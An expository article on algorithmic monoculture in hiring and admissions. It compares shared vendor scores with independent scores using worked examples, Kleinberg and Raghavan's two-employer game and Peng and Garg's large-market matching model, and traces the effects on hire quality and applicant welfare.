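# Algorithmic Monoculture and Applicant Welfare

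## What a shared score is and how it can help or harm applicants

Algorithmic monoculture means that many employers, colleges or lenders judge applicants with the same predictive model, so each applicant gets the same or nearly the same score everywhere. In a polyculture, each decision-maker forms its own estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the two arrangements spread the errors differently among applicants.

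Suppose that Ada applies for similar jobs at five employers. She would be worth 80 out of 100 to each of them, but none can know this before hiring her. All five use the same vendor's model, which scores her 66, and make offers only to applicants who score 70 or more. That one error leads all five to reject her, and applying to another of the vendor's clients would bring another rejection. Ben applies to the same employers and would be worth 70 to each. The model scores him 75, so he gets five offers and takes the job he likes best.

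If each employer instead scores Ada with its own model, about as accurate as the vendor's, one model might also give her 66 while the others give her 84, 68, 89 and 77. She would then have three offers. Ben's score would also vary between employers, so he may well get an offer from his second choice but not his first. A shared model gives every employer the same error, whether it helps or hurts the applicant, while separate models each make their own.

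### True value, noise and score

Most of the terms here come from *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many employers and many applicants. An applicant's *true value* is how good he or she is for the decision-makers. They would all agree on it if they could observe it, but none of them can. Each has only an *estimated value*, or *score*, which equals the true value plus *noise*, a random error that can raise or lower the score. The idea of hidden quality plus noise is much older than hiring algorithms. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) traces it to work by Phelps in 1972.

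If *v* is the true value and *X* the noise, an applicant to *m* employers has these scores in the two regimes:

- Monoculture: *v* + *X* at every employer, with the same *X* each time.
- Polyculture: *v* + *X*₁ at one employer, *v* + *X*₂ at the next, and so on up to *v* + *X*ₘ, where each error is a separate and unrelated draw.

Peng and Garg usually assume the noise has the same distribution in both regimes. This keeps accuracy equal and so isolates the effect of sharing, although a vendor with data from many clients may predict better than an employer working alone.

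"Independent scores" is a slightly loose name for polyculture, since only the errors are independent. Ada's five separate scores average about 77, and a much weaker applicant's five scores would scatter around a much lower number. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a hiring example with two firms and a pool of applicants, half of them highly productive and half not. The firms' signals agree perfectly if their screening systems draw on one source of information. With different sources, the noise is independent, but the signals still agree in part because both reflect how productive the applicant is.

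Real markets lie between the two regimes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines a monoculture broadly, as any state in which many decision-makers rely on the "same or similar" algorithms. It reports that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that many buy from the same few vendors. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

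Pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied, shows how the mixture arises. Applicants to its clients played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and 12 of the games were the same for every job. For each client, pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from that of random people in the pymetrics database. Forty-two of the models each screened applicants at more than one company, which is monoculture in the strict sense. Elsewhere the models differed, but they used data from the same games. An applicant who played badly was therefore affected at every client, while an error caused by one client's odd choice of employees to train on affected applicants only at that client.

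Castera and colleagues treat score sharing as a matter of degree. Their model of college admissions keeps the spread of scores at each college fixed and varies how strongly applicants' scores at different colleges are correlated. A standardized test raises this correlation even without an algorithm, because every college that considers the test sees the same score. If applicants can choose whether to submit a test, the correlation can also differ between groups of applicants in the same market.

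### Cutoffs, fixed places and stable matching

The story of Ada and the five employers unfairly keeps the *cutoff*, the lowest score that gets an offer, at 70 in both regimes. An employer with a given number of openings must raise the cutoff if too many people accept and lower it if positions stay empty. Five separate scores give everybody five chances to clear 70, so at that cutoff the five employers would hire more people in total than they would using the vendor's score. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that anyone who reasons with one fixed threshold implicitly assumes that there are more jobs under polyculture. Without evidence for that assumption, a fair comparison has to assume *fixed places*, meaning that the number of openings does not depend on how employers score people. The cutoff then rises when scores are separate. At a cutoff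 of 85, Ada would still get an offer, but only one.

Cutoffs determine which colleges would make each applicant an offer, but not where each applicant ends up, because applicants have preferences too and can accept only one offer. The models therefore use the notion of a *stable matching*, which comes from Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). An assignment is unstable if some applicant prefers a certain college to their own assignment, and that college would rather have them than someone it admitted. A stable assignment has no such pair of applicant and college.

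Gale and Shapley also gave a procedure that always finds a stable matching. Each applicant first applies to their favourite college. Each college puts its best applicants on a waiting list, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and each college compares the newcomers with the people on its list, keeps the best of the whole group, and rejects the others. This repeats until every applicant is on a list or has run out of colleges, and then each college admits the people on its list.

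The following example uses invented numbers to show how the procedure works on scores. A bank and an insurer have one opening each, and Ada, Ben and Carla want a job at either.

| Applicant | True value | Prefers | Vendor's shared score | Bank's own score | Insurer's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | Bank | 66 | 66 | 84 |
| Ben | 70 | Bank | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Carla | 60 | Insurer | 68 | 68 | 62 |

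Under the shared score, Ada and Ben apply to the bank, which tentatively accepts Ben and rejects Ada, while the insurer tentatively accepts Carla. Ada then applies to the insurer, which rejects her because her score of 66 is below Carla's 68. Ben gets the job at the bank, Carla gets the one at the insurer, and Ada gets neither.

With separate scores, the first round goes the same way because the bank's own score happens to have the same errors as the vendor's. Ada then applies to the insurer with a score of 84 and replaces Carla. Carla applies to the bank, but it keeps Ben because he scored 75 and she scored 68. Ben ends up at the bank and Ada at the insurer.

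Both assignments are stable, but only with respect to the scores. Under the shared score, the insurer would replace Carla with Ada if it knew Ada's true value, but it can't learn that from its data. Peng and Garg deliberately build this asymmetry into their model: applicants know which employers they prefer, while employers have only estimates of applicants' value. They also use the fact that, in a very large market, a stable matching is equivalent to a set of score cutoffs. Each applicant goes to their favorite employer among those whose cutoffs they meet, and the cutoffs are the ones at which every employer exactly fills its places.

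Few labour markets run Gale and Shapley's procedure, although some school systems do. For ordinary hiring, a stable matching is an idealization of the outcome after all the offers, refusals and second offers.

### Four measures of how a market does

Arguments about monoculture often go wrong because people slide between four quantities that can move in different directions. The little market has all four.

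Employers care about the *quality of hires*, which is the total or average true value of the people who get jobs. It is 130 under the shared score (Ben and Carla) and 150 under separate scores (Ben and Ada).

The *number of applicants left with nothing* is one in both regimes, because three applicants compete for two openings. This assumes that the number of openings is fixed and that employers fill them all. Some decisions have no fixed number of openings. A lender with enough money can lend to everyone above its bar, and the pymetrics models, as Bommasani and colleagues analyse them, recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5, however many there were. In such settings, sharing a model can change how many people suffer *systemic rejection*, a refusal from every decision-maker to which they applied. It may therefore change how many people never get past the software even when it doesn't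 change how many are without a job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the number who never get past the software matters much by itself.

A shared score can change which applicants go unmatched even when the number stays the same. Ada gets no job under the shared score and Carla gets none under separate scores, but the unmatched rate is one in three either way. If the shared model's errors fall more heavily on one group, that will also show up in who goes unmatched.

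Another measure is *how much successful applicants like their place*. Peng and Garg measure it as the employer's average position on the applicant's own list, among applicants who got a job. Under the shared score, Ben and Carla both get their first choice. Under separate scores, Ben gets his first choice and Ada gets her second. Because this average leaves out everyone without a job, it can look excellent even when the market has shut out the wrong people.

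In this example, the shared score gives the employers worse hires, but the applicants they hire get jobs they like better. Different scoring errors would have changed the result. If both the bank and the insurer had underrated Ada, separate scores would also have left her without a job. If the vendor had scored all three applicants correctly, the shared score would have placed her at the bank. The example shows that a shared score can affect employers and the applicants they hire differently, but it takes models of whole markets and data to learn whether the difference usually runs in the same direction.

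*Applicant welfare* is how well applicants fare, which includes the last three measures and the money and effort they spend on applying. Peng and Garg mention that application fees at US colleges ran as high as $100 in the 2022–23 season, and applicants also have to write essays, take tests and fill in forms. How much of this is worthwhile depends on the regime. Ada's second application is of some use if the insurer will assess her afresh, but under a shared score it shows another employer the same 66.

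A shared assessment can save applicants time. For example, pymetrics reused the results of its games for any further application within 330 days, so someone who applied to several of its clients usually had to play only once. Poor results were also reused for 330 days.

### Where the term comes from

The word "monoculture" comes from farming. A region that plants a single crop may do very well until a pathogen arrives that the crop can't resist, and then it loses the whole harvest. Computer security adopted the comparison early. Geer (2004) called a computing monoculture a danger to national security in the debate *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* But Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, thought the usual view of software monocultures was too simple, and argued that uniform software with some automated variation built in is a sensible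 defence. Castera and colleagues credit the phrase "algorithmic monoculture" to a 2003 article by Goth.

Concern about monoculture in decisions about people first took hold in credit. After the 2008 financial crisis, legal scholars wrote that lenders had come to assess borrowers in similar ways, and that their methods failed together when the economy worsened. In this account, as with a single crop struck by disease, the shared method works well until an outside shock hits everyone who uses it.

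Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked what happens without a shock, and Peng and Garg credit them with starting the formal study of the subject. In their model, two firms can rank candidates with a common algorithm or with their own evaluators. They found that both firms can have good reason to choose the more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires between them. By "social welfare" they mean the total quality of the people hired, which measures the employers' gain and not applicant welfare. Candidates in the model have no preference between employers and accept any offer. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that particular applicants being locked out of the market is a significant concern, but a different one from theirs. In the market of Ada, Ben and Carla, social welfare in their sense is lower under the shared score, although just as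 many people have work and more of them have the job they wanted.

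## Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two employers

Kleinberg and Raghavan derive their result from a very small game, and the result depends on details that are easy to miss.

### The game

Two employers have one opening each and choose from the same pool of candidates. Since neither can observe the candidates' true values, each relies on a ranking that may contain mistakes.

An employer can have its own staff rank the candidates, which Kleinberg and Raghavan call using a human evaluator, or it can use an algorithm. Only one vendor sells the algorithm, so if both employers use it they receive the same ranking, with the same mistakes. Two human evaluators make their mistakes independently. A model that one employer built for itself would play the same role as a human evaluator.

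Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the accuracy of a ranking with a single number, which is H for the human evaluators, who are all equally accurate, and A for the algorithm, with A greater than H. They make three assumptions about accuracy. First, the probability of each possible ranking changes smoothly with accuracy. Second, as accuracy grows without limit, the probability that the ranking is correct approaches 1. Third, higher accuracy gives a better first choice on average from the full pool of candidates, and one that is at least as good on average when some candidates have already left the pool.

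Both employers know H and A, and each decides whether to use a human or the algorithm. One employer, chosen at random, then hires the top candidate in its ranking, and the other hires the highest candidate in its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer. An employer's payoff is the expected true value of the person it hires, and the quality of hires is the sum of the two payoffs.

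*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that an employer can't gain by departing from its ranking, even if it has seen whom its rival hired and knows which method its rival used. This holds if nothing about the candidates distinguishes them in advance and a ranking is more likely to put any two of them in the right order than the wrong one. This paper's Kleinberg is Robert, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original model.

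### Two rankings of equal accuracy

Suppose for the moment that the algorithm is no better than a human. Does it matter whether the employers share it?

Kleinberg and Raghavan get their cleanest results from the *Mallows model*, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which a ranking's probability depends on how many pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. At accuracy 2, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking half as likely, and at accuracy 3, a third as likely. At accuracy 1, all rankings are equally likely, so the ranking is no better than a random order.

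Take Ada, Ben and Carla again. Their true values were 80, 70 and 60, which on a scale from 0 to 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0. With accuracy 2, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Carla | 0 | 8/21 |
| Ada, Carla, Ben | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Ada, Carla | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Carla, Ada | 2 | 2/21 |
| Carla, Ada, Ben | 2 | 2/21 |
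| Carla, Ben, Ada | 3 | 1/21 |

The first employer hires Ada with probability 12/21, Ben with probability 6/21 and Carla with probability 3/21. Its hire is worth 0.714 on average, whichever method its rival uses.

If the employers share a ranking, the second one hires the second-ranked candidate. This is Ada in 6 cases out of 21, Ben in 9 and Carla in 6, so the second hire is worth 0.5 on average. The average total quality of the two hires is 1.214.

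If the second employer has its own ranking, its hire depends on who has gone:

- Ada has gone (probability 4/7). The second employer's ranking puts Ben above Carla two times out of three, so its hire is worth 0.333 on average.
- Ben has gone (2/7). The ranking puts Ada above Carla 16 times out of 21, and the hire is worth 0.762.
- Carla has gone (1/7). The ranking puts Ada above Ben two times out of three, and the hire is worth 0.833.

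Weighted by their probabilities, these come to 0.527, and the quality of hires rises to 1.241. The second employer gains 0.027 by using a ranking that is no more accurate than the one it could have shared.

The gain comes from the cases in which the two rankings have different candidates at the top. If both have the same person at the top, the second employer has to take its own second choice, which is no better on average than the second choice on a shared list. If the tops differ, which happens four times in seven here, the second employer can still hire its own first choice. So independence pays if, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on that list. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a *preference for the first position*. If π and σ are the two rankings, and π₁ and π₂ are the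 values of the first and second candidates on π, the condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

This is not obvious, because disagreement between the rankings is evidence against the first choice. In the example, the first candidate on a list is worth 0.214 more than the second on average, but only 0.048 more when the other ranking puts a different candidate first. The advantage is still positive, and four sevenths of 0.048 is the 0.027 that the second employer gained.

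Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the same choice with a single hiring committee that has two places to fill. After ranking the candidates and hiring the top one, the committee can either hire the runner-up or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the best remaining candidate on the new list. Whenever the condition holds, the committee should meet again, even though nobody has learned anything overnight.

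### From two conditions to the result

A more accurate algorithm gives an employer a better first choice, but if both employers use it, the second to hire loses the benefit of an independent ranking of the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox also requires a *preference for weaker competition*, meaning that the second employer does better if the first used a less accurate ranking, because the first is then less likely to have taken the best candidate.

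The theorem states that if both conditions hold, then for any human accuracy H there is some higher algorithm accuracy A at which using the algorithm is each employer's best choice whatever the other does (a *dominant strategy*), even though the quality of hires would be higher if both used humans.

Let F(H) and F(A) be the expected value of the first hire when the first employer uses a human or the algorithm, respectively. Let S(AH) be the expected value of the second hire when the first employer uses the algorithm and the second uses a human. S(AA), S(HA) and S(HH) are defined similarly. Each employer is equally likely to go first, so its payoff is the average of one F and one S.

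1. Against a rival with a human evaluator, the algorithm is always better: F(A) + S(HA) > F(H) + S(HH). Either kind of ranking is independent of the rival's, so the only difference is that the algorithm is more accurate.
2. Against a rival with the algorithm, the algorithm is better only if F(A) + S(AA) > F(H) + S(AH). When A equals H this fails. The F terms are then equal, and S(AH) exceeds S(AA) because of the preference for the first position.
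3. When A is very large, the inequality in step 2 holds. The algorithm's ranking is then almost certainly correct, so two employers who share it hire the two best candidates, and no other arrangement can improve on that.
4. Both sides of the inequality change continuously with A. Somewhere above H there is therefore an accuracy A* at which they are equal, and an employer whose rival uses the algorithm doesn't care which method it uses itself.
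5. At A*, the quality of hires when both use the algorithm is F(A) + S(AA), which equals F(H) + S(AH). By the preference for weaker competition, S(AH) is less than S(HH). So the quality of hires is below F(H) + S(HH), which is what two human evaluators would achieve.
6. Now raise A very slightly above A*. The algorithm becomes strictly better against either kind of rival. The gap in step 5 was more than zero, so a small enough rise doesn't close it.

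The proof shows that at least one such accuracy exists for every H, but not that the range of such accuracies is wide or that any real vendor's product falls inside it.

### The example with a better algorithm

Let the human evaluators stay at accuracy 2 and the algorithm improve to 2.17. The payoffs to an employer are then:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses a human | 0.6207 | 0.6146 |
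| Employer uses the algorithm | 0.6380 | 0.6177 |

In both columns, the payoff in the bottom row is higher, so both employers choose the algorithm. Each then gets 0.6177, but would have gotten 0.6207 if both had used their own human evaluators. The total quality of their hires is therefore 1.235 instead of 1.241.

When the first employer adopts the algorithm, it gains 0.017 and its rival loses 0.006, so the quality of hires rises to 1.253, the highest of the three arrangements. When the second employer adopts it too, that employer gains only 0.003 and its rival loses 0.020, so the quality of hires falls.

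The paradox needs an algorithm that is better than the humans by just the right amount:

| Accuracy of the algorithm | Quality of hires, both using it | Quality of hires, both using humans | What the employers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 1.227 | 1.241 | One uses each method, or both choose at random |
| 2.17 | 1.235 | 1.241 | Both use the algorithm |
| 2.30 | 1.250 | 1.241 | Both use the algorithm |

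Below about 2.14, an employer whose rival already uses the algorithm prefers to keep its human evaluator. Above about 2.22, two employers sharing the algorithm hire better people than two employers using humans. Between these figures, both employers adopt the algorithm and hire worse people than if both had used humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own map of the Mallows model has the same pattern, with a band where only one employer adopts the algorithm, then a strip where both adopt it and are worse off, then a large region where both adopt it and are better off.

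### The likeness to Braess's paradox

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their result to a paradox about road traffic. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), an English translation of Braess's 1968 German article, gives an example in which a new road makes every journey longer.

Six cars per unit of time travel from one place to another by two routes. Each route has a stretch that is quick when empty but clogs easily, taking 10 times the number of cars on it, and a long stretch that takes 50 plus the number of cars. With three cars on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83. Planners then build a link that joins the two quick stretches and takes 10 plus the number of cars on it. Judging by existing traffic, drivers expect the new route to take only 70, so they switch until two cars use each of the three possible routes. Each quick stretch then carries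 four cars, and every journey takes 92. No driver can do better by changing route alone, but everyone would be better off if the link closed.

The algorithm corresponds to the new link in Braess's network. It is an optional addition that each employer has reason to use, but both would be better off if it were removed. Congestion arises because the algorithm's list has only one top candidate, so the employer that hires second has to take the next one. The comparison is not exact, since Braess's drivers use all three routes, while both employers end up using the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan also relate the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players has a dominant choice, but when both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. The payoffs at accuracy 2.17 have this form.

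Both paradoxes also occur only under certain conditions. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report a 1997 result by Pas and Principio that the new road does harm only if traffic is between about 2.58 and 8.89 cars per unit of time. Below that range everybody takes the new road and gains, and above it nobody uses the road.

### What happens to the three candidates

The same probabilities determine how the candidates fare. One of the three always goes without a job, and the question is who.

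| Chance of ending up without a job | Ada (best) | Ben (middle) | Carla (weakest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking, accuracy 2 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Two independent rankings, accuracy 2 | 11.6% | 28.6% | 59.9% |
| Shared algorithm, accuracy 2.17 | 12.7% | 27.5% | 59.8% |
| One employer with the algorithm at 2.17, one with a human at 2 | 10.7% | 28.1% | 61.2% |

Under a shared ranking, the candidate ranked last goes without a job, which happens to Ada in 3 of the 21 cases. Under independent rankings, she goes without a job only if the first employer hires someone else and the second ranks the other remaining candidate above her, which happens in 17 of 147 cases. The three candidates are worth 1.5 together. Subtracting the average value of the one without a job gives 1.214 for the shared ranking and 1.241 for independent rankings, which matches the earlier figures.

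When accuracy is equal, sharing a ranking lowers Ada's chance of a job by 2.7 percentage points, raises Carla's by the same amount, and leaves Ben's unchanged. With three candidates in the Mallows model, Ben's chance is unaffected at any accuracy. When both employers use the same ranking, one error in it can be enough to shut Ada out or get Carla in.

The transfer disappears if rankings carry no information. Hedden and Raghavan work through that case for three candidates and two employers. With random rankings, a given candidate is jobless in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one in three either way. The transfer also disappears if rankings are perfect, because Carla is then always the one without a job. Sharing a ranking affects candidates' chances when rankings are informative but imperfect.

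Within the range of the paradox, however, Ada's risk of having no job rises by 1.1 points when both employers move from human evaluators to an algorithm of accuracy 2.17. Ben's risk falls by 1.0 points and Carla's by 0.1. The algorithm is better than a single human at keeping Carla out, but two employers using the same list no longer have a second chance to spot Ada.

If a job is worth the same to each of the three candidates, they lose nothing as a group, and only the employers lose from the fall in the quality of hires. Ada would still have reason to complain. Peng and Garg consider candidates' preferences between employers in their model of a larger market.

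### Which kinds of noise produce the effect

The theorem applies wherever its two conditions hold, so its reach depends on how rankings go wrong.

In the Mallows model both conditions hold for any number of candidates with any values. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution about this result because the model ignores how far apart the candidates' values are. An evaluator is as likely to confuse an outstanding candidate with a hopeless one ranked next in the true order as to confuse two candidates who are nearly equal. One can therefore make the harm from monoculture arbitrarily large by choosing the values.

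In the other family of models, employers rank candidates by the noisy scores described earlier, and whether the two conditions hold depends on the shape of the noise. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both hold for three candidates, whatever their values, when the noise is Gaussian (the bell curve) or Laplace (a sharper peak with fatter tails).

Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument shows why a runner-up is a riskier hire than he or she looks. Once an employer has taken the top candidate from a shared list, that candidate's score is a ceiling on the scores of everyone left. With Gaussian noise, a ceiling makes two candidates' scores less likely to be in the right order, and the lower the ceiling, the less reliable the order. The same tends to hold for Laplace noise, and if the ceiling is below both candidates' true values, their scores are equally likely to fall in either order. An independent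 ranking lets the second employer compare the remaining candidates without this distortion.

With a third kind of noise, the Gumbel distribution, sharing a ranking has no effect. Gumbel noise leads to the *Plackett-Luce model*, in which the ranking can be built from the top down by filling each place at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be chosen. The second place on a shared list therefore has the same odds as the first place on a fresh list that leaves out the hired candidate. The second employer gains nothing from a fresh ranking of equal accuracy, so each employer should use the most accurate ranking available.

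The second employer can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. This happened when Kleinberg and Raghavan simulated Laplace noise with 15 candidates whose values came from a uniform distribution. The proof for three candidates relies on only two being left after the first hire, so it doesn't carry over to longer lists. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open whether the result for Gaussian noise extends beyond three candidates.

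The preference for weaker competition can also fail with three candidates, as one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples shows. The candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the noise is usually 1 up or down but very occasionally 10. The more accurate algorithm is no better than a human at picking the best candidate, but it picks the second-best more often and the worst less often. The employer that hires second therefore does better against a more accurate rival. If the second-best candidate is gone, its human evaluator almost always finds the best one, and the hire is worth about 3. If the worst is gone, the evaluator ranks the other two in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, and the hire is worth about 2.75 on average.

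Anyone who can simulate the candidates' values and the noise can test whether the two conditions hold in a particular case. But employers don't observe true values, so they seldom know the shape of their noise. Three plausible shapes give three different answers about sharing, and it is hard to see how an employer could tell from its own records which one applies.

Raghavan, writing with Hedden, also questions whether private rankings are independent. Human evaluators share cultural biases, and hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people who speak with a non-native accent. Separate algorithms often use overlapping training data and the same résumés. If two private rankings contain many of the same mistakes, the second employer's ranking adds less new information, and private rankings have less of an advantage over a shared one.

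### How large the loss is

The losses calculated so far for ordinary cases are small. In the example, the quality of hires falls by 0.5% when the algorithm's accuracy is 2.17, and by at most about 0.8% anywhere in the harmful range. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% for a case with Gaussian noise and three candidates whose values are drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero.

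They also found the paradox with three employers choosing from four candidates, using the Mallows model with candidate values between 0 and 1, a human accuracy of 1.75 and an algorithmic accuracy of 2. All three employers choose the algorithm and get about 0.551 each, whereas they would have got about 0.552 with human evaluators. The effect can therefore occur with more than two employers, but a difference of 0.001 would be too small to see in any real hiring record. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly note that a loss of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time without a sudden failure to draw attention to it. Hedden and Raghavan call the gap modest and stress that it arises only under particular conditions.

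Kleinberg and Raghavan also model five employers who hire from six candidates in a fixed order that everyone knows. Each employer picks the method that suits it best, given what the earlier ones chose. If the algorithm is less accurate than the humans, all five use humans. If it is only slightly more accurate, only the first employer uses it, and if it is much more accurate, all five do. Between these extremes, a computer search found all 16 possible sequences of choices that begin with the algorithm, including some in which employers alternate between the two methods.

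Percentages are a poor measure of the harm, however, because they depend on where zero is set. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow a candidate's value to be negative, meaning the person would produce less than they cost in wages. They can therefore construct cases where the quality of hires is positive when employers use human evaluators and negative when both use the algorithm.

Suppose we subtract 0.62 from every candidate's value in the example, so that Ada is worth 0.38, Ben −0.12 and Carla −0.62. The probabilities of the rankings stay the same, because rankings in the Mallows model don't depend on the values. The employers' choices also stay the same, because every payoff falls by the same amount. The quality of hires is now about +0.0015 with two human evaluators and about −0.0046 with the algorithm at accuracy 2.17. The loss is still 0.006, but it now takes quality from slightly positive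 to slightly negative. This is a loss of about 400%, a figure that means very little because it depends on the constant we subtracted.

The change of sign also depends on the model's rule that each employer must hire somebody. An employer free to leave the job empty would do so rather than take an expected loss. If no candidate has a negative value, the problem with percentages goes away, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that under broad conditions the loss is at most a factor of two.

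## Who gets a place, and which place, in a large market

Peng and Garg add applicants' preferences between employers, which the two-employer game leaves out. They find that employers using a shared score hire weaker applicants, but that everyone who gets a job gets their first choice.

### The model

There are *m* employers, each with the same number of openings. Together they have room for a share *S* of the applicants, where *S* is less than 1 and doesn't depend on how employers score people. There are so many applicants that if those of a given quality each have a 60% chance of a job, exactly 60% of them get one.

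Each applicant ranks the employers in order of preference. Every order is equally likely, whatever the applicant's true value, so no employer is more popular than another. All applicants apply to every employer and prefer any job to none.

Since nothing distinguishes one employer from another, they all have the same cutoff. Peng and Garg prove that each way of scoring has only one such cutoff, and therefore only one stable matching.

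### One score or the best of many

Under a shared score, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one employer clears it at all of them. An applicant with true value *v* gets a job if

*v* + *X* > cutoff,

where *X* is the one shared error.

Under separate scores, an applicant needs just one employer to rate them highly enough, so only the highest of the *m* scores matters:

*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₘ) > cutoff.

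If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single error is at most *x*, the chance of getting a job is 1 − *F*(cutoff − *v*)ᵐ.

The cutoff is higher under separate scores, as it was for Ada's five employers: applicants have extra chances to clear it, and without a rise more people would have jobs than there are openings. (One sentence in the 2023 version of the paper has the lower cutoff under separate scores, but this is a slip: it contradicts the result that it explains, and the 2024 version corrects it.)

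### A market with 25 employers

Peng and Garg illustrate the model with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, and openings for half the applicants. An applicant with a true value of 0.8 is therefore better than 80% of the others, and the best possible set of hires is everyone above 0.5.

Under a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5. An applicant with true value *v* has a score between *v* − 0.5 and *v* + 0.5, and the chance that it exceeds 0.5 is *v*. These chances average one half, so all the openings are filled.

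If 25 employers scored applicants separately and kept the cutoff at 0.5, 96% of applicants would get at least one offer. The employers must raise the cutoff until only half do. At a cutoff of *P*, applicants with a true value below *P* − 0.5 get no offers, and everyone else gets at least one with probability 1 − (*P* − *v* + 0.5)²⁵. The average probability over all applicants is 1.5 − *P* − 1/26, leaving out a term smaller than a billionth, and it equals one half when *P* is 25/26, or about 0.96.

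The two ways of scoring treat particular applicants very differently:

| True value | Shared score: gets a job, always the first choice | 25 separate scores: gets a job | 25 separate scores: gets the first choice | 25 separate scores: average position of the job on the applicant's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% | 6.6 |
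| 0.8 | 80% | nearly 100% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 1.9 |

When employers use separate scores, they collectively almost never hire applicants from the lower half of the field or fail to hire those well inside the upper half. When they share a score, an applicant better than 80% of the field has a one-in-five chance of getting no job, and an applicant in the lower half has a real chance of getting one.

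The same calculation for different numbers of employers shows how the market changes as it grows:

| Scoring | Cutoff | Average true value of hires | Applicants who get their first choice | Average position of the job on the applicant's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, any number of employers | 0.50 | 0.667 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Separate, 2 employers | 0.67 | 0.696 | 35% | 1.3 |
| Separate, 5 employers | 0.83 | 0.730 | 22% | 2.1 |
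| Separate, 25 employers | 0.96 | 0.749 | 14.5% | 4.5 |
| Separate, 100 employers | 0.99 | 0.750 | 13% | 7.0 |

With 25 employers, separate scores bring the average true value close to 0.75, the highest possible. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's game, the choice between shared and separate rankings usually changed the quality of hires by a few percent at most. Here the gain from separate scores is 4% with two employers and 12% with 25.

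The ranks in the last column are hard to compare across market sizes, because getting a seventh choice out of 100 is a better result than getting a fourth choice out of five. But the share of applicants who get their first choice keeps falling as employers are added, even after the quality of hires has stopped improving.

### Why separate scores find the best applicants

Under separate scores, no employer knows more than it would under a shared score, and the employers don't exchange information. Everyone hired scored at least 0.96 with the employer that took them, but their true values average only 0.75. An employer that makes an offer has usually overrated the applicant, which economists call the *winner's curse*.

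The market nevertheless sorts applicants well because someone overrates almost every applicant, and by almost the same amount. In the example, a single error has a standard deviation of 0.29, while the highest of 25 errors averages 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Each applicant's best score is therefore close to their true value plus 0.46, so ranking applicants by best score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by true value.

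Peng and Garg call noise *maximum concentrating* if the highest of *n* errors is almost certain to be very close to its own average when *n* is large. Gaussian noise and any noise with fixed upper and lower limits have this property. Roughly, it requires that large errors become rare faster than they do under an exponential distribution.

For such noise, they prove that as the number of employers grows, the chance of a job approaches 1 for every applicant whose true value is above a threshold and 0 for everyone below it. The threshold is the true value that would just fill the openings if employers could observe true values, which is 0.5 in the example. The proof has three steps:

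1. Let *t* be the cutoff minus the average highest error. An applicant with true value *t* has a best score that, on average, exactly equals the cutoff.
2. An applicant slightly below *t* gets a job only if their highest error is well above average, and an applicant slightly above *t* misses out only if it is well below. With enough employers, both become very unlikely.
3. Nearly everyone above *t* therefore gets a job and nearly everyone below it does not. Since the employers hire exactly a share *S* of the applicants, *t* must be very close to the threshold for the best possible hires.

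In the example, *t* is 0.96 − 0.46, which is 0.5.

For example, if Ada's true value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.7, and each has one score, Ben's is higher about 40% of the time. If each has 25 separate scores, Ben's best is higher than Ada's best only about 3% of the time. Ben can get a job while Ada gets none only if his best score beats hers, so this outcome is rare too.

When employers share a score, mistakes in who gets a job are as common with 1,000 employers as with two, because each applicant still has only one score and the cutoff is the same.

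Separate scores can therefore lead to better hires than a shared score that is much more accurate. Suppose that 25 employers each have errors of up to 1 in either direction, twice as large as before. The average true value of their hires is still 0.745. A shared score could match this only if its errors were no larger than about 0.13. If all of a vendor's clients adopted a model only somewhat more accurate than their own methods, the quality of their hires would fall.

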